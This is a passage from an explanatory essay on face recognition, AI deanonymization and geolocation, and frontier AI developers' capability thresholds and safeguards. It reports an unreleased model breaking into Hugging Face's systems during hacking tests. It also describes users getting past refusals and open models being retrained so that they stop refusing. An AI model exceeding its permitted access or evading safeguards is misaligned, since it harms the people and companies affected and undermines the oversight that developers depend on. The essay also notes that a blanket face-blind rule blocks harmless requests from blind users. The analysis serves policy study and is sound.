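(The 50 million is a count of downloads. Some of those people had probably deleted the app, and only a minority can have owned the glasses, since Meta's partner EssilorLuxottica sold about seven million pairs in 2025.)

Ryan Daniels, a Meta spokesperson, called the findings "merely evidence" that the company was exploring such features. He said nothing had shipped to consumers and that Meta had made no final decision. Nobody could use the feature, but Meta had been shipping the software for it for months while saying publicly that it was still considering the idea.

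Meta removed the code in an update on 5 June. EFF, which had confirmed WIRED's findings by inspecting the app's code without running it, reported that the models, the database and the recognition alerts were all gone. Meta denied that the timing was related to WIRED's article, according to *Meta pulled facial recognition code from its smart glasses app* (Constantin, 2026). This is hard to believe, because the code had been there since January and disappeared within about a day of the article. The company would not tell WIRED whether the system would return, or what it had done with any data from internal tests.

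Meta did not abandon the idea. In July Andrew Bosworth, its chief technology officer, confirmed that the company was still considering face recognition for the glasses. In August a Meta patent appeared for a system that recognises who is in view, saves a clip whenever one of those people does something, and edits the clips into highlights. One of the patent's examples is a dinner party, according to Cox (2026) in *Meta Patents AI Glasses to Use Facial Recognition to Identify People*. Companies patent many things they never sell, so the patent is only slight evidence that Meta will sell such a system.

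On 29 October two of the senators opened a wider inquiry into the glasses and asked for answers before Thanksgiving. Slashdot's *Two US Senators Raise Privacy Concerns About Meta's 'Pervert Glasses'* (2026) quotes parts of their letter about the privacy of bystanders and Meta's use of recordings to train AI, but none about face recognition. By early December there was no public sign that Meta had released NameTag.

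### From people the wearer knows to any stranger

Meta was reportedly considering letting the glasses name two groups of people: those the wearer already knew through a Meta service, and those the wearer might not know but who had a public account on a service such as Instagram. Naming the first group would be much like Facebook's old tag suggestions, but for people seen in person instead of in photos. Naming the second would identify strangers, even though Meta did not plan to let wearers identify everyone they saw.

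The same three models could serve either version. The difference is the gallery, and its size has a large effect on errors. Suppose that a wearer passes 1,000 people in a day, none of them in the gallery, and that the software has a false match rate of one in 10 million:

| Gallery | People in it | False candidates per face | Passers-by wrongly matched per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| The wearer's contacts | 500 | 0.00005 | 0.05, or one every 20 days |
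| Contacts of contacts | 100,000 | 0.01 | about 10 |
| Public accounts on a large network | 1 billion | 100 | nearly all |

The false match rate would have to be about one in a trillion to bring the last row down to one wrong match a day. Glasses would need a rate close to that to announce a name as someone walks past, but not to show the wearer a few candidates, which is roughly what I-XRAY did.

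Storage is a second obstacle. At 1,024 bytes each, templates for 500 contacts take up about half a megabyte, which fits easily on a phone. Templates for a billion accounts take up about a terabyte and would in practice have to sit on Meta's servers. The company's statement that it is "not building a central face database" therefore matters more than its promise to be thoughtful, because the glasses can't name most strangers if Meta keeps to it.

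But a company can drop such a promise with a software update, and the app's users might not notice. Meta used software updates to add the NameTag models in January and remove them in June.

A product could also start to identify strangers without a central database. The senators asked whether wearers could upload pictures of people they know, including public figures, to a personal gallery. If so, "people I know" would cover anyone whose photo the wearer had. According to Constantin, the NameTag code also stored unrecognised faces on the phone. The glasses could then alert the wearer when a woman they had seen before reappeared, and if the wearer later learned her name, it would apply to every earlier sighting.

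EFF described the code as able to identify strangers in public, while according to Horne it compared faces with templates already on the phone. Reading the code could show that the parts were there, but not whose faces Meta would eventually have loaded.

Even the narrow version raises the consent problem that European regulators faced in 2012, because the software has to make a template of every passer-by to find out which ones are friends. In a letter from Senator Edward Markey's office (2026), the senators asked how Meta would get "affirmative express consent" from every bystander. It is hard to see how it could. Deleting each unmatched template immediately would reduce the harm, but the software would still have made the template without consent, which the Illinois act forbids.

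EPIC added that limiting the names shown to wearers would not limit what Meta itself could learn, because it could still use the glasses to track people. Matching faces on the phone resolves this objection if the templates stay there.

### The case for the feature

According to *Meta CTO confirms facial recognition in AI glasses* (Hutchinson, 2026), Bosworth said that blind people's main request to Meta is to know who is in the room with them. He said they want this only for "people I know", not a worldwide database. He also said he had heard much the same from a group for veterans with brain injuries, who may forget who they are talking to and how they know them.

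Glasses that name people would considerably help those who can't recognise faces. A blind person entering a meeting has to ask which colleagues are there or wait for them to speak, while a sighted person sees at once. People with prosopagnosia, who can see faces but not recognise them, may fail to greet close relatives out of context. Google's 2013 ban on face recognition on Glass had ruled out apps for them. The senators opposed Meta's plan but accepted that the technology might offer "real benefits" to blind users.

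Bosworth is an interested party, and Meta has not published the requests. Blind users' need is still real, and the option in the first row of the table would meet most of it. A blind user with 500 contacts would seldom hear a wrong name, and could check by saying hello. This need supports building a gallery of people who have agreed to be in it, but not searching Instagram.

Meta could also have limited the feature to people who need it. In the memo, the conference for the blind was instead the first stage of a general launch, and the remarks about distracted critics raise the suspicion that Meta chose blind users partly for good publicity.

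Opponents worry most about other wearers. In a letter published by the ACLU of Massachusetts (2026), a coalition warned that the feature would help abusers find and track women, and that immigration agents could use it to identify immigrants and protesters. Some agents had reportedly worn Meta's glasses on operations. A contacts-only version would be of little use to an agent facing a crowd of strangers, but it would give less protection from an abusive former partner, who already has the victim's name and photos.

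### General models that refuse to name people

A chatbot that accepts pictures can sometimes name the person in one without a gallery of known faces. Its developers train it on huge numbers of captioned images, and it learns the faces of people who appear in many of them, though nobody chooses who these people are. Removing a face from the chatbot is harder than deleting templates, as Facebook did, because no separate record of each face exists.

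In July 2023 Kashmir Hill reported in The New York Times that OpenAI was holding back GPT-4's ability to identify people from their faces. Sandhini Agarwal, a policy researcher at the company, told Hill that the model recognised mainly public figures, such as people with a Wikipedia page. It recognised OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, but not other employees, so it was much worse than PimEyes at identifying strangers.

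That September, OpenAI described its tests in *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023), its safety report on the version of GPT-4 that could analyse pictures. The testers used public collections of photos of celebrities and members of Congress, and photos of OpenAI staff to stand in for private people. After OpenAI trained the model to decline requests to identify people, the model refused more than 98% of them, and its accuracy at naming people fell to 0%.

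That 0% measures the refusals. The model may still have been able to recognise faces, and a user who got around the refusals might have got a name. Face search engines run by separate companies have no such refusals, which is probably why people who wanted to identify strangers kept using them.

Here too, the restriction affected blind users. OpenAI had tested the model with Be My Eyes, an app that describes surroundings to blind people, and by September 2023 about 16,000 blind users were trying it. Many asked for descriptions of people's faces, including their own. OpenAI acknowledged that sighted people get this information by looking, and said it hoped to describe faces without naming anyone.

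The company later treated voices the same way. Its *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports that an early version of the speaking model refused to identify a speaker 83% of the time when it should have, and the released version did so 98% of the time.

Leading developers' published rules differ in what they restrict:

- OpenAI's usage policies, as revised in October 2025, forbid building face recognition databases without the consent of the people in them, and live biometric identification in public places for law enforcement.
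- Anthropic's documentation for its Claude models says that customers may not use them to name people in images. In 2024 its published instructions told Claude to answer as if it were "completely face blind", which covered celebrities as well as private people.
- Google's policy of December 2024 forbids using its generative models to track or monitor people without their consent, or to process biometric data without any consent the law requires.

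Of the three rules, Anthropic's covers pictures most broadly and is the easiest to apply, because the model does not have to work out who is famous or who has agreed. It also blocks harmless requests, as the Glass ban did. None of the three depends on an error rate. They are ordinary usage rules, separate from the companies' frontier safety policies, which deal with much larger dangers.

Developers can enforce such rules only on models they run themselves. Someone who downloads an open model can retrain it to stop refusing.

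### Working out where someone took a photo

A model that does not name faces may still reveal a lot from the rest of a picture. In April 2025, users noticed that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 was very good at guessing where photos were taken. OpenAI told TechCrunch that it had safeguards against identifying private individuals in images. Locating a photo is another way to find a person, but the company presented this ability as useful, saying it could help in emergencies.

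In *Doxing via the Lens*, Luo, Lu and colleagues (2025) asked o3 where 50 photos of people in ordinary surroundings were taken. It came within a mile of the correct location for 60% of them. With only 50 photos, the true rate could be anywhere from about 46% to 72%, and the researchers chose the photos by hand, so the figure may not hold for other people's photos. In a later version of the study, they tested 11 models on 500 photos, and the models consistently beat people without special training.

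A location guess accurate to within a mile is alarming, but it usually isn't precise enough to find someone's home. In a city with 10,000 people per square mile, about 31,000 people live within a mile of any point. The greater risk may come from combining the guess with other information. In 2011 the Carnegie Mellon team made its searches workable by limiting them to one city or one college. A model that narrows a face search from a country of 330 million people to a neighbourhood of 31,000 cuts the number of false candidates about ten-thousandfold, as long as the person lives near where they took the photo.

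### Linking anonymous accounts to people

Language models can also identify people without a picture. People who write under a pseudonym often mention their job, their city, their hobbies or an old employer, and a patient investigator could always identify some of them from such details. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Paleka and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model could do this cheaply for many accounts.

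The researchers started with 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked their accounts to their real identities. They removed the identifying details and gave what remained to an AI agent with internet access. The agent correctly identified 67% of the users, and about nine in ten of the names it gave were right. That is roughly 226 correct names, 25 wrong ones and 87 people it did not name.

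In further tests the team had models match profiles that belonged to the same person, such as a Hacker News account and a LinkedIn page, or two parts of one person's Reddit history. At the same 90% precision, the best method with a language model found 68% of the pairs, while the best method without one found almost none. That is a larger improvement than neural networks brought to face recognition between 2013 and 2018, although the two measures are not directly comparable.

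The choice of people is the main reason for caution. To check their answers, the researchers studied users who had at some point made their identity public, and such people are probably careless about what else they reveal. Someone hiding from a violent partner or a government would write differently. The researchers deliberately did not try to unmask truly anonymous people, so nobody knows how much lower the success rate would be for them.

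The precision would also fall if many of the accounts belonged to people the agent could not find. If it could find the owners of only 100 of 1,000 accounts, and still gave a wrong name for about 7.4% of all accounts, as it did in the test, it would name about 67 people correctly and 74 wrongly. More than half of the names it gave would be wrong. Face searches have the same weakness when the person in the probe is not in the gallery.

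As with FindFace, someone who wants to punish an anonymous critic may not bother to check the name first.

The laws that restrained photo tagging do little to stop someone from using a model to link two accounts by their text. The Illinois act and the EU's scraping ban do not apply, because the model makes no face template. European data protection law does apply, since it covers any information about an identifiable person, but regulators would have to find out who ran the search, and a private individual with a chatbot subscription is much harder to find than Clearview.

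## 2023 to 2026: how frontier AI developers set capability thresholds

The usage rules that stop chatbots from naming faces apply however good a model is at recognising people, but the same developers' frontier safety policies call for stronger safeguards only once a model can do something specific and dangerous. METR, a research group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, proposed the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first such policy that September. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to write one. By December 2025, twelve companies had published policies, nine of which set capability thresholds, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

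### From a severe harm to a safeguard

Eleven of the twelve policies cover biological weapons, which make a convenient example. A developer starts with the harm, such as an attack that kills thousands of people, and works out how someone might cause it with a model's help. The attacker has to choose a pathogen, obtain it, grow it and spread it. The developer asks which of these steps would stop most people who tried. For a known pathogen, the main obstacle is probably a lack of skill.

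The developer then describes an ability that would remove the obstacle. Anthropic describes a model that can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use such a weapon. This description, which includes no test score, is the capability threshold.

Next, the developer chooses tests. Developers can't have people carry out a real attack to see how much the model helps, so they use substitutes. These include questions about laboratory work and "uplift trials", in which one group plans an attack with the model's help and another plans without it. Testers also have to draw out the model's best performance, because careless testing can make a dangerous model look safe. In 2024 Anthropic admitted that some of its tests had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or keeping the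 best of several attempts (Anthropic (2026)).

Models improve between one round of tests and the next, so a developer also needs a warning level below the threshold. Anthropic's first policy set that level at a sixth of a dangerous model's "effective compute", which is the amount of computing used in training, adjusted for better methods. Anthropic dropped the figure in October 2024 because it could not predict the gap between the warning level and the threshold that precisely. Google DeepMind calls its warning level an "alert threshold". In 2025 its Gemini 2.5 Pro model reached the alert threshold for help with cyberattacks, although Google judged that it had not reached the capability threshold.

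The last step is to attach safeguards. Anthropic's 2024 plan to prevent its models from being used to make biological and similar weapons had four layers: limits on who could use the model, software that checked questions and answers in real time, slower checks afterwards, and a rapid response when somebody found a way past the first three. Developers also promise to protect the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, because a thief could retrain a stolen model to stop refusing harmful requests.

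### Compute, capability, outcome and risk

A threshold does not have to describe an ability. Laws and policies use four kinds:

| Kind | What it measures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | Arithmetic operations used in training | 10^25 in the EU's AI Act, 10^26 in California's law |
| Capability | What the model can do | Helping a science graduate make a known biological weapon |
| Outcome | The size of the harm | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage, in California's law |
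| Risk | The chance of a given harm | One catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, in aviation |

Compute works best for deciding which developers a rule covers, because a company can calculate it before training starts and the result is hard to dispute. But it is a poor measure of danger. In one of its worked examples, Anthropic assumes that training methods become three times as efficient each year. At that pace, a model that needs 10^26 operations to train today would need about a ninth as many in two years, and would fall below California's threshold with its abilities unchanged. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) defines frontier AI by its capabilities and sets no fixed amount of compute.

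Some developers use both compute and capability thresholds. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to explain how the company complies with California and EU law, uses compute thresholds. The company's main safety policy, which OpenAI (2026) describes as still the foundation of its approach, does not depend on them.

Capability is more directly related to the danger, and a developer can test for it before anyone gets hurt. But a test only approximates the real task. A model may score well on questions about growing a virus and still be little help to someone in a laboratory with the wrong equipment.

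Outcome thresholds state most plainly what people want to avoid, but an outcome can be observed only after it has happened, so a developer still has to work backwards to the abilities that could cause it. Meta's policy does this by listing catastrophic outcomes, describing scenarios that could lead to them, and basing its threshold on whether a model would "uniquely enable" one of those scenarios. Read literally, "uniquely" would exempt any model whose rivals already offered the same help.

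People ultimately care about risk, since a small chance of a huge disaster and a large chance of a smaller one may deserve the same precautions. But risk is hard to estimate. Suppose a developer will accept at most a one-in-10,000 chance per year that its model contributes to a biological attack. If 20 groups attempt an attack each year and the model raises each group's chance of success to three in a million, the yearly chance is about one in 17,000, which is within the developer's limit. With 100 groups, it rises to about one in 3,300, well over the limit. Nobody knows the number of groups to within a factor of five, let alone how much a model improves their chances.

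Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung proposed in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) that developers use risk estimates to help set capability thresholds, then rely mainly on those capability thresholds to make decisions. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models takes a similar approach. Companies that sign it must define measurable tiers based on capabilities, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. They may also include risk estimates in the tiers.

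### What Anthropic promised, and what it changed

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described itself as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that, under that policy, the company would pause if a model reached the next level before the safeguards were ready.

Anthropic withdrew that commitment in February 2026, when it rewrote the policy. The current version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, took effect in July. It separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally", referring to the industry recommendations. It argues that if one careful developer pauses while the others carry on, the least careful developers set the pace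 and the careful one loses its influence. The company concedes that this situation has not yet arisen.

Anthropic still promises to delay in two narrower cases. The first is if it has a model above its threshold for automated research and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It would then delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The second is if every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures and Anthropic's own are weaker. Both promises depend on Anthropic knowing a lot about competitors' unreleased models, and it admits that it often won't.

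Anthropic has replaced its old commitment to pause with a report on its models' risks, published every three to six months. Each report must include the risk that remains after safeguards and the reasons for accepting it. No public evidence shows that the old commitment ever stopped a model, so it is hard to know whether Anthropic would have kept it under pressure. Still, readers could check whether Anthropic had paused when the 2025 policy required it to, while under the 2026 policy they mostly have to judge whether its reasons for continuing are good.

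The policy has also become less specific about safeguards. Earlier versions listed the controls that each future level would require. Anthropic found such lists "overly rigid" and now describes the argument a developer should be able to make, for example that using or stealing the model will not make small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI (2023) published its first Preparedness Framework in December of that year. It scored models from low to critical in four categories: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomy. Before revising the framework in April 2025, OpenAI had promised not to release any model that presented more than a "medium risk", according to Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025). The promise applied to a model's score after safeguards, so OpenAI could still release a model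 that scored higher without them.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) keeps two capability levels. A model at the High level makes an existing danger significantly worse, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place before releasing it. A model at the Critical level creates a new kind of danger, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place while it is still developing the model. A model meets the Critical threshold for cybersecurity if, without human help, it can produce "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" (attacks that use flaws the software's makers do not know about) against many important, well-defended systems. It also meets the threshold if it can plan and carry out a novel attack on a well-defended target, given only a general goal.

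The 2025 revision also let OpenAI relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Anthropic rewrote its own policy ten months later because of much the same worry about competitors.

Google DeepMind's first framework, from May 2024, was largely a plan that the company hoped to have working by early 2025. Version 3.0, from September 2025, defines each "critical capability level" as the minimum set of abilities a model would need to cause severe harm by a foreseeable route. A model reaches the first level for weapons of mass destruction if it "provides low to medium resourced actors uplift in reference scenarios", with enough extra expected harm to count as severe. This wording combines thresholds for ability, outcome and, through the word "expected", probability. Google has also warned since early 2025 that whether it follows its own framework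 may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones.

### Safeguards for a risk that nobody could rule out

The first important test of these policies came on 22 May 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4. The company applied stronger safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), because it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed its biological weapons threshold, although it had not established that it had. In one uplift trial, people who used the model to plan how to acquire a biological weapon scored about two and a half times as high as people who had only the internet.

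Anthropic's decision followed from a change to its policy the previous October. Until then, it had measured its models against tests fixed in advance. The revised policy required evidence that a model was "sufficiently far" from a threshold, so when the evidence became unclear, the safeguards applied by default. Two months after Anthropic's decision, OpenAI took a similar precaution with biology for its ChatGPT agent.

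However, eight days before the release, Anthropic had narrowed the range of attackers that ASL-3 security had to withstand. The standard already excluded the most sophisticated employees working for a foreign state, and the revision extended the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that a biological attack was more likely to come from one of many users getting round the model's refusals than from an employee stealing the weights. This is plausible, but a standard does not tightly bind a company that can revise it a week before having to meet it.

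Smaller lapses came from the wording of the rules. In the policy's first year, Anthropic finished one round of tests three days late. It also replaced some placeholder tests of autonomy without first amending the policy, as the policy arguably required. The company judged that these lapses posed minimal risk and concluded that it needed more flexible rules and better tracking of its compliance.

### Astra reaches OpenAI's Critical level

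In December 2025, OpenAI was already planning as though each new model could pose a High risk (Coulton (2025), in *OpenAI*), and in February 2026 it released the first model it treated as High for cybersecurity. Its decisions about its Astra model took less than a month. On 7 August it announced that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical (OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026)). On 1 September it concluded that Astra was Critical, and two days later it released the model as GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026)).

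OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on a public test of turning known flaws into working attacks, but might have seen the answers in training. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 serious, more recently published flaws in V8, the software that runs web pages' code in Google's Chrome browser. During this test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In separate assessments by experts, it took control of a computer through a well-defended browser and gained full administrator rights on a well-defended operating system. This is unusually direct evidence for a capability threshold, because breaking into a real browser is very close to the harm itself, much closer than biological tests can come.

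Because of the threshold, OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development, required monitoring whenever the model used tools, and at first limited its most advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers. Such monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

It is harder to judge whether the safeguards were strong enough. On OpenAI's collection of attempts to get round the rules, Astra refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden help with hacking, up from 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of succeeding, an attacker would have an even chance of getting through at least once in about eight attempts. Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI has other layers that can block an answer or ban an account, so the true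 odds should be worse for the attacker. But the framework's standard for safeguards, "sufficiently minimize", has no numerical threshold, and OpenAI itself decided that Astra had met it.

The most awkward incident for the framework came in July 2026, when an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while OpenAI was testing the model's hacking skills. Astra was the first model OpenAI classed as Critical, so the model that broke in had not received that rating. OpenAI believes the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the break-in, but it had not applied its monitoring to all of its internal research. The company had been watching for a certain level of ability, but a weaker model did real damage because it was not properly contained.

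OpenAI responded by pausing some training for two weeks and announcing that it would revise the framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) links the rewrite to both the break-in and Astra. Six weeks later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to document why a large training run is safe before continuing it, whether or not the model had crossed a threshold. In November, OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which describes its safeguards for research, internal use and public release.

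### A research threshold that is hard to define

Anthropic has had more trouble with its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. The worry is that models could improve their successors so fast that every other danger arrives before anyone has prepared for it. But there is no single act, like breaking into a browser, that shows a model can speed up research.

In March 2025 Anthropic split the threshold in two. A model would cross the lower one if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, and the higher one if it could dramatically accelerate progress. By February 2026 the company was finding it hard to rule out that its models had crossed the lower threshold, and admitted that its judgements were "more subjective than we would like". It decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed that threshold, but still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model. The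 current policy has no threshold for entry-level work.

Anthropic has a single research threshold, which a model can meet in two ways. The first is to be able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost. The second is for the company to "observe or expect" AI capabilities improving at twice the normal rate, with automation plausibly responsible for much of the increase. The normal rate is the fastest that Anthropic has seen over at least three generations of models without much help from AI. Doubling it means making two years of progress in one, so if effective compute normally grows ninefold in a year, it would grow 81-fold (9 × 9), not 18-fold.

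Anthropic has adjusted this definition twice since February. In April it clarified that it meant the rate of progress, not researchers' productivity. In July it added that the threshold would not be met if progress was steady or slowing, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. Under this wording, AI could be doing most of the research without the threshold being met, if other things were holding progress to an ordinary pace.

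The word "expect" in the definition lets Anthropic treat the threshold as met before the evidence is complete, which is the purpose of a warning level. But outsiders can't easily check an expectation, and Anthropic may remove details of its training methods from the public versions of its risk reports. Crossing the threshold does not by itself oblige Anthropic to stop training. It triggers a list of plans, including logs of all critical AI development and ambitious security research. If Anthropic removes important information from a risk report on such a model, at least one outside reviewer must examine the report. The recommendations for the whole industry are tougher and include security that could resist well-resourced attackers and controls that would stop even a company's chief executive from misusing its models.

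### No threshold for surveillance

None of the twelve policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists surveillance or the loss of anonymity as a danger. The dangers they list most often are biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research. A few developers also cover harms other than mass casualties and runaway AI. NVIDIA's policy includes large-scale unlawful discrimination, and Cohere's includes discrimination and the sexual exploitation of children, so a policy in this format could also include privacy.

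The laws do not require a threshold for surveillance either. California's requires large developers to publish how they set thresholds for "catastrophic risk", which it limits to models that help with weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or escape their developer's control. Like California's law, New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, covers deaths, injuries and large financial losses. The EU's code comes closest to covering surveillance. Its four compulsory categories are weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, but it also directs developers to consider other risks, including those to privacy. A developer could therefore set a tier for surveillance under the code, but does not have to.

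OpenAI's framework shows why surveillance is a poor fit for capability thresholds. The company tracks a danger only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either sudden or impossible to remedy. It defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Under this definition, loss of anonymity would not count as severe by itself, however many people it affected. A stalker who identifies a woman from her photograph may do irreparable harm, but only to one person. A government that can identify everyone at a protest affects far more people, but it may not injure any of them, and the harm to those who stay home as a result is not measured in dollars.

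Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh recommend setting thresholds in advance for harms that are widespread and hard to reverse, and monitoring continuously and adjusting early for harms that build up slowly. This suggests a better reason to leave surveillance out of the thresholds. It usually grows gradually, as an agency buys more cameras or searches more databases, so there may be no moment at which a test would catch it. But surveillance can also be widespread and hard to reverse, in which case their approach would call for a threshold.

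Developers handle surveillance through usage rules instead. Anthropic's safety policy notes that non-catastrophic risks also matter, but leaves them to the company's Usage Policy and its research on AI's effects on society. Usage rules apply to every model from its first day, but they don't require a developer to test how good a new model is at finding people, or to hold the model back if it is very good at it.

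### Persuasion moves from a threshold to a usage rule

Persuasion was one of four categories with capability thresholds in OpenAI's 2023 framework, so a model that was too good at changing people's minds would have needed stronger safeguards before release. The 2025 revision removed it. OpenAI said it would instead deal with persuasion through its instructions for how models should behave, a ban on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Fortune reported that safety experts disagreed about the revision as a whole: some praised its clearer categories, while others had concerns.

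Five months later, Google DeepMind did the opposite and added harmful manipulation to its critical capability levels. The two companies had access to much the same research, so they probably disagreed about which rules work better rather than about what the models could do. The EU code of practice requires its signatories, including OpenAI, to assess harmful manipulation whether or not their own frameworks cover it. No comparable rule would require a developer to assess surveillance if it decided to leave that out.

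### Anthropic's dispute with the defence department

In early 2026 the US defence department wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models, which already ran on its classified networks, for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop two restrictions, on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. The department replied that it had no interest in mass surveillance, which it said was illegal anyway, but that a supplier could not dictate how it used a product.

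Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in a statement on 26 February that the law had not kept up with AI. Agencies can buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record may reveal little, but AI can combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life, across a whole population. So a promise to obey the law would still permit much of what the restriction was meant to prevent.

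The next day President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label intended for suppliers that a foreign adversary might use to sabotage American systems. Anthropic sued. On 26 March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked both measures. On 8 April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a second designation, which the defence department had made under a different law. Under the two rulings, Anthropic could work with other agencies but was shut out of defence contracts while the cases continued.

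Anthropic lost a major customer because it kept its restrictions. OpenAI signed its own agreement with the department within hours of Hegseth's announcement. After public criticism, it added a clause against intentionally using its systems for domestic surveillance of Americans.

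## Which lessons from face recognition carry over to capability thresholds

When face recognition went from sorting photo albums to identifying strangers, no law or company policy had set an accuracy threshold that would trigger stricter rules. Frontier AI developers are trying to set similar thresholds for their own models in advance, and the history of face recognition suggests six lessons. Other researchers have used evidence about AI models to argue for versions of most of these lessons. The parallels with face recognition, the safety-margin calculations and the verdicts are new inferences, and one technology's history is weak evidence about another's future.

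### A threshold must name its measure and conditions

In NIST's 2018 test, a Microsoft algorithm missed 0.45% of the people in a gallery of 12 million when testers didn't apply a strict match threshold, and 15.8% when they did. If a law had required safeguards for any face search that was "99% accurate", it would have been unclear whether the law covered this algorithm.

Results for language models can vary even more with the test. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes a test in which OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of the examples of a common software flaw. Another team gave the same model better tools, and it exploited 71% at the first attempt and 100% when it could try several times. That model is long out of date, but the gap came from how it was tested. A failed test is therefore weak evidence that a model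 can't do something, although a successful test can show that it can.

Published thresholds often leave such conditions out. Pistillo (2025), in *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'*, collects criticisms of this kind, including that people could reasonably disagree about what OpenAI's first framework meant by "meaningfully improved assistance" with weapons. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) asks whether a threshold for attacks on well-defended systems assumes a novice or an expert user.

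Anthropic has had trouble with the wording of its own thresholds. According to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026), the company wrote in April 2026 that it was "hard to be confident" whether a model passed its lower threshold for biological and chemical weapons, and that, on a very literal reading, many models had already passed the upper one.

Anterola and colleagues also compare two models from that month on a 32-step simulated attack on a company's network. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the attack in six of ten attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in two of ten, though with so few attempts the difference could be chance. OpenAI classed GPT-5.5 as High and added safeguards. Anthropic's policy had no threshold for cyberattacks, so Mythos Preview's higher score triggered no requirements. Anterola and colleagues suggest a common minimum, under which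 any model that completes the whole attack even once within a fixed computing budget would get extra safeguards. Outsiders with the same results would agree on whether a model had crossed that threshold.

The best argument against such precise thresholds is that developers can aim for the number, or the number can stop being a useful measure. A supplier can meet Virginia's 98% minimum for police software by loosening the match threshold. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, note that thresholds emphasize what people can measure, even where that captures only part of the risk. They want legislators to be able to replace a measure as well as update its value.

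The lesson applies to capability thresholds, but a threshold doesn't have to be permanent. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) recommends agreeing on the threshold while designing a test instead of debating it after seeing the results. A developer can follow that advice and still switch to a better test later, provided it explains the change.

### What surrounds a model can make it dangerous

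Much the same software can group the photos in an album or name a stranger, depending on which gallery of images it searches. In a talk at UVA Law, Kashmir Hill described a detective in Gainesville, Florida, who had a stack of unsolved cases with photos from cash machines and bank counters. Florida's own system had found no matches, but Clearview produced one after another. Clearview may have had better software, but it was also searching billions of pictures from the web. A test of the algorithm alone would have missed that advantage.

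Anterola and colleagues make a similar point about AI models with a simple formula:

expected yearly harm = number of attempts × chance of success × harm per success

Anterola and colleagues calculate how much a model adds to this figure, then multiply by a factor for how the developer releases it. The factor is 1 if anyone can use the model through the developer's own service. It is lower if the developer vets its customers, and can be higher if anyone can download the model and remove its safeguards. Suppose that vetting cuts the factor to 0.1 and free downloads raise it to 3. The same model, with the same test scores, then does 30 times as much expected harm when anyone can download it as when the developer vets its customers. Nobody has measured these factors well, and Anterola and colleagues say that the values they use are their own assumptions.

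Clearview hosted its face recognition service, so it could monitor searches and intervene. It set up an alert for Hill's face, and when a police officer searched for her, the company called and told the officer not to talk to her. A developer that hosts its own AI model can watch for dangerous use in much the same way, but it can't monitor copies that people have downloaded.

Current frameworks cover this unevenly. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) argues that current frameworks tell developers what to do as capability rises but contain "little about who downstream may obtain that capability". In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues want auditors to examine a company's security, internal use of AI and decision-making, because a model can do harm without being released, as in OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face. *A Framework for the Private Governance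 of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that rules should apply to firms rather than models.

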